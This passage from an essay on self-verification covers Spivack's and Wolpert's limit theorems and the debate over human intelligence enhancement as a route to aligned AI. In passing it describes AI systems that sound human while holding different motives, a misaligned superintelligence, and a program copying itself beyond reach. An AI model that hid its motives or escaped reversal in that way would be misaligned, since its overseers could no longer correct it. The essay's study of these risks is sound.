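Spivack concludes that the world needs several different institutions, but the theorem doesn't favour several over one. If a network of courts and regulators follows a computable procedure, it is itself an institution of the kind he describes, so it has the same limit.

His case for diversity rests on two other results. In the first, he divides the claims into *k* regions and assumes that each role in an institution concentrates on a single region. Covering every region then takes at least *k* different roles, which follows almost immediately from the assumption. The second, from *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, concerns a finite set of claims. Checkers may certify more of these claims together than any one of them does alone, but only if they can certify different claims.

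This matches the example of the engineers' blind spot. But Spivack gives each checker a fixed set of claims it can certify, which leaves out random lapses. Five engineers with identical training still catch one another's slips of attention, and Freivalds's check becomes more reliable when the same program repeats it with fresh coin flips. The proofs also don't show how much real institutions differ from one another, so finding that out takes studies like SCORE.

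In *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008), David Wolpert found a limit on groups that doesn't assume anyone reasons like a computer. He considers *inference devices*, which can be people, computers or measuring instruments. Someone sets the device up to address a question, and it then answers yes or no. A device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about the quantity's value, some setup guarantees the right answer.

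Every device fails on something. If the question is "Will this device answer no?", both possible answers are wrong.

The theorem about pairs is more surprising. If any set-up of one such device can occur together with any set-up of another, at most one of the two can infer the other's answers.

1. If Alice can infer Bob's answers, she can be set up for the question "Will Bob answer yes?" Her answer is then certain to be the same as his.
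2. If Bob can infer Alice's answers, he can be set up for the question "Will Alice answer no?" His answer is then certain to be the opposite of hers.
3. Both set-ups can occur together. Alice and Bob would then have to give the same answer and opposite answers, which is impossible.

This argument doesn't depend on speed, memory or the laws of physics, so it would apply even to a device that could solve the halting problem. It rules out a civilisation in which every member can infallibly infer every other member's conclusions, but Alice can still infer everything about Bob if he can't do the same to her. Both can also be right about nearly everything people want to know, because the contradiction requires two questions chosen to conflict. A whole civilisation treated as one device must also get some question about its own answer wrong, but nobody would have much reason to ask that question.

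Wolpert raises a more serious worry in his 2022 essay, that the members of a civilisation may share a blind spot consisting of ideas none of them can form. He regards language as the most important cognitive prosthesis people have developed, but a very limited one. Mathematics may have the same limits, because people formulate it in language. Adding more people who think in the same language wouldn't help.

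Wolpert notes that when single cells joined to form larger organisms, the new organisms could carry out computations that a lone cell couldn't. He expects such transitions to continue. He also describes a feedback loop in which tools extend people's minds, and the extended minds produce better tools. If he is right, augmented minds or new kinds of mind could reach some of the missing ideas. But he is extrapolating from a few past transitions, and someone who gains a new ability may not be able to tell what they still lack.

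A civilisation can check its beliefs without an outside mind, as long as the results of its tests could have come out differently. The SCORE teams shared their training and methods with the people whose work they tested, and about half of the replications still failed. Raye concludes from the lack of an outside checker that collaboration can't remove blind spots. Nobody will point out a false belief that everybody holds, but its consequences can still reveal it. A bridge built on a mistaken theory can fall down even if every engineer accepts the theory. Errors with no visible consequences are the most likely to survive, but the most dangerous are those whose first consequence is fatal, because nobody can learn from them afterwards.

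### The case for enhancing people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think building a superintelligent AI system with the wrong goals would be this kind of fatal error. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses an alternative. Governments would first stop frontier AI development. Enhanced human researchers would then spend years or decades working out how to build reliably aligned AI systems.

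The proposal depends on a claim about self-verification. Yudkowsky and Soares think the alignment problem is probably solvable, but that people today are not intelligent enough for their belief in a solution to be good evidence that it works. They compare present researchers to alchemists, who repeatedly thought they had learned how to make gold. Someone who understands nuclear physics is in a different state of knowledge from someone who merely feels enlightened, and it should be possible to tell the two apart, but the alchemists couldn't.

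They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might manage it. Such people would still make mistakes, but they might notice when they were rationalising and stop being systematically overconfident about unfamiliar problems. If so, the premise Augmentation would be misleading in practice, because more intelligence would shrink the unverified part as well as move it.

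The evidence for this is thin. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little data. But he also spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory that never succeeded, so even he couldn't reliably tell which of his ideas would work. In Fleming's experiment, people who were equally good at a task differed in how well they recognised their own errors. This suggests that there is room to improve this ability, but not that greater intelligence would improve it. Among language models, the better problem-solvers gained no more than the others from checking their own answers.

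Yudkowsky and Soares argue for enhancing people rather than asking a more intelligent AI system to do the work, because humans come "pre-aligned". Modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else, and even the most intelligent people alive have ordinary social motives. An AI system can sound human while having very different motives. Their conditions are that the people chosen should already be visibly altruistic, their intelligence should increase slowly, and they should work in an institution with well-designed incentives. Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is reasonable to worry that the group might seize power.

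Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped develop logical induction, asks more broadly whether human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity (*HIA and X-risk part 1*, posted as tsvibt, 2025). One of his main arguments is the *reversal test*, which Nick Bostrom proposed for such questions. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so an increase would probably help.

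Another argument concerns problems that allow only one attempt. Someone trying to build a powerful AI system can try many times and learn from each failure, as long as the failures are harmless, but someone trying to make the first such system safe can't learn from its failure and has to work out the answer by thinking. More intelligence should therefore help more with safety than with building the system. Benson-Tilsen adds that if everyone had access to enhancement, most people would become better at restraining a dangerous minority.

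### Whether enhanced people would keep their values

A common reply is that enhancement doesn't avoid the problem of trusting a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed how hard it is for an agent to approve an equally capable successor by proof. People trust the next generation without any such proof, because in their experience earlier ones turned out well enough.

The experience may not apply to the people in these proposals. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Benson-Tilsen aims to create many people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. By his figures, that is one person in a trillion. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so such a person has probably never existed. He would reach this level by combining genetic variants that already occur. This is somewhat reassuring because many healthy people carry each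 variant, but nobody has carried them all at once.

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai gives a reason to think values could fail under such a change. AI systems often behave badly in situations unlike those they were trained in, and Dai suspects that human values have the same weakness. He worries that AI systems could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development doesn't keep up. Greater intelligence could do this too.

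Dai regards moral and philosophical reflection as one of people's safety mechanisms. A commenter on his post replied that reflection is dangerous and that instinct guards against it. Someone may believe that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and hold back only because it feels wrong. If the commenter is right, it helps that enhanced people would have ordinary emotions, but they would also be better at constructing arguments for ignoring them.

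In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen collects the objections to his own position. He doesn't accept all of them, but he says some give him real pause. Several concern verification.

- Other people would be worse at noticing when the enhanced were mistaken, overconfident or lying, because society has no experience of such people.
- The first large group of them might form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and check one another less.
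- Enhancement would probably aim at IQ, because IQ is easy to measure. It might therefore make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

He also finds an answer to the reversal test. Institutions have adapted to people as they are now, so a large change in intelligence in either direction might disrupt them. The present level could therefore be the safest for now, and this would not be a coincidence.

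A commenter on the same post thinks that intelligence isn't the missing ingredient. Millions of very intelligent people are alive today, and almost none of them work on reducing the risks of AI. That is weak evidence about what they would do in a world that took the risks more seriously, but it suggests that very intelligent people can have poor judgement about priorities.

### Speed, reversibility and the people left unaltered

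Changing people is much slower than changing programs. The *Overview* favours germline engineering, in which doctors would create a baby from a cell whose genome they had altered or selected, but the baby would then have to grow up. Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait. However, many of the relevant genes matter mostly in childhood, and Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that adults could gain at most two or three standard deviations.

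Estimates of the total delay are guesses. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one reader estimates about 50 years. Someone suggests in reply that the technology could be ready in 5 to 10 years with several hundred million dollars of funding, not counting the time the children need to grow up. A participant in the 2023 discussion of *We have to Upgrade* expects that enhanced people could keep up with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most.

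Advocates largely accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement can't run alongside AI development and that the race has to stop first. *New cause area* (2026) also makes a pause the top priority, but argues that having enhanced researchers in 40 years instead of 50 could still lower the risk by perhaps a percentage point. As a route to safe AI, enhancement is therefore mostly a way to use the time a pause would provide, and it can't replace the pause.

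Slow augmentation leaves more time for verification. Other people can observe an enhanced child for about twenty years before she has much power, whereas an AI system's successor could take over its work within a day. But if doctors keep using the same method, a fault that appears only at age thirty will by then be present in everyone enhanced in the meantime.

Mistakes would also be harder to undo. An engineer can restore the previous version of a program, unless the program has copied itself elsewhere or already done something irreversible. Nobody can give an adult back the genome she would have had, and she may pass the change on to her children. She couldn't have consented to it, and nobody has the right to switch her off. External tools such as search engines and proof checkers are easier to reverse because people can stop using them. Brain emulation, which simulates a scanned brain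 on a computer, would make copying and restoring possible again. But the *Overview* considers it the method most likely to distort a person's values, partly because the brain regions most important to values are especially hard to model.

Slow enhancement would leave plenty of unaltered people, at least at first, because most adults alive when it began would gain little from it. They could compare the enhanced with themselves. That comparison matters because small changes in values add up. Suppose values could be counted, and each generation kept 99% of what the previous one valued. The fiftieth would then keep only about 60% of what the first had valued. Each generation might see almost nothing wrong with its children, but comparing the fiftieth directly with unaltered people would reveal the difference.

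Unaltered people could check some of the work of enhanced people by running a proof through a proof-checking kernel, repeating an experiment or judging a debate. But if enhanced people announced that they had solved the alignment problem and couldn't express the solution in a form that a weaker checker could test, everyone else would have to take their word for it.

If every new child were enhanced, unaltered checkers would disappear within about a century. If everyone had been enhanced by the same method, the whole population would be like the engineers who all took the same course. To keep its checkers independent, a civilisation would have to use several methods of enhancement or leave some people unenhanced.
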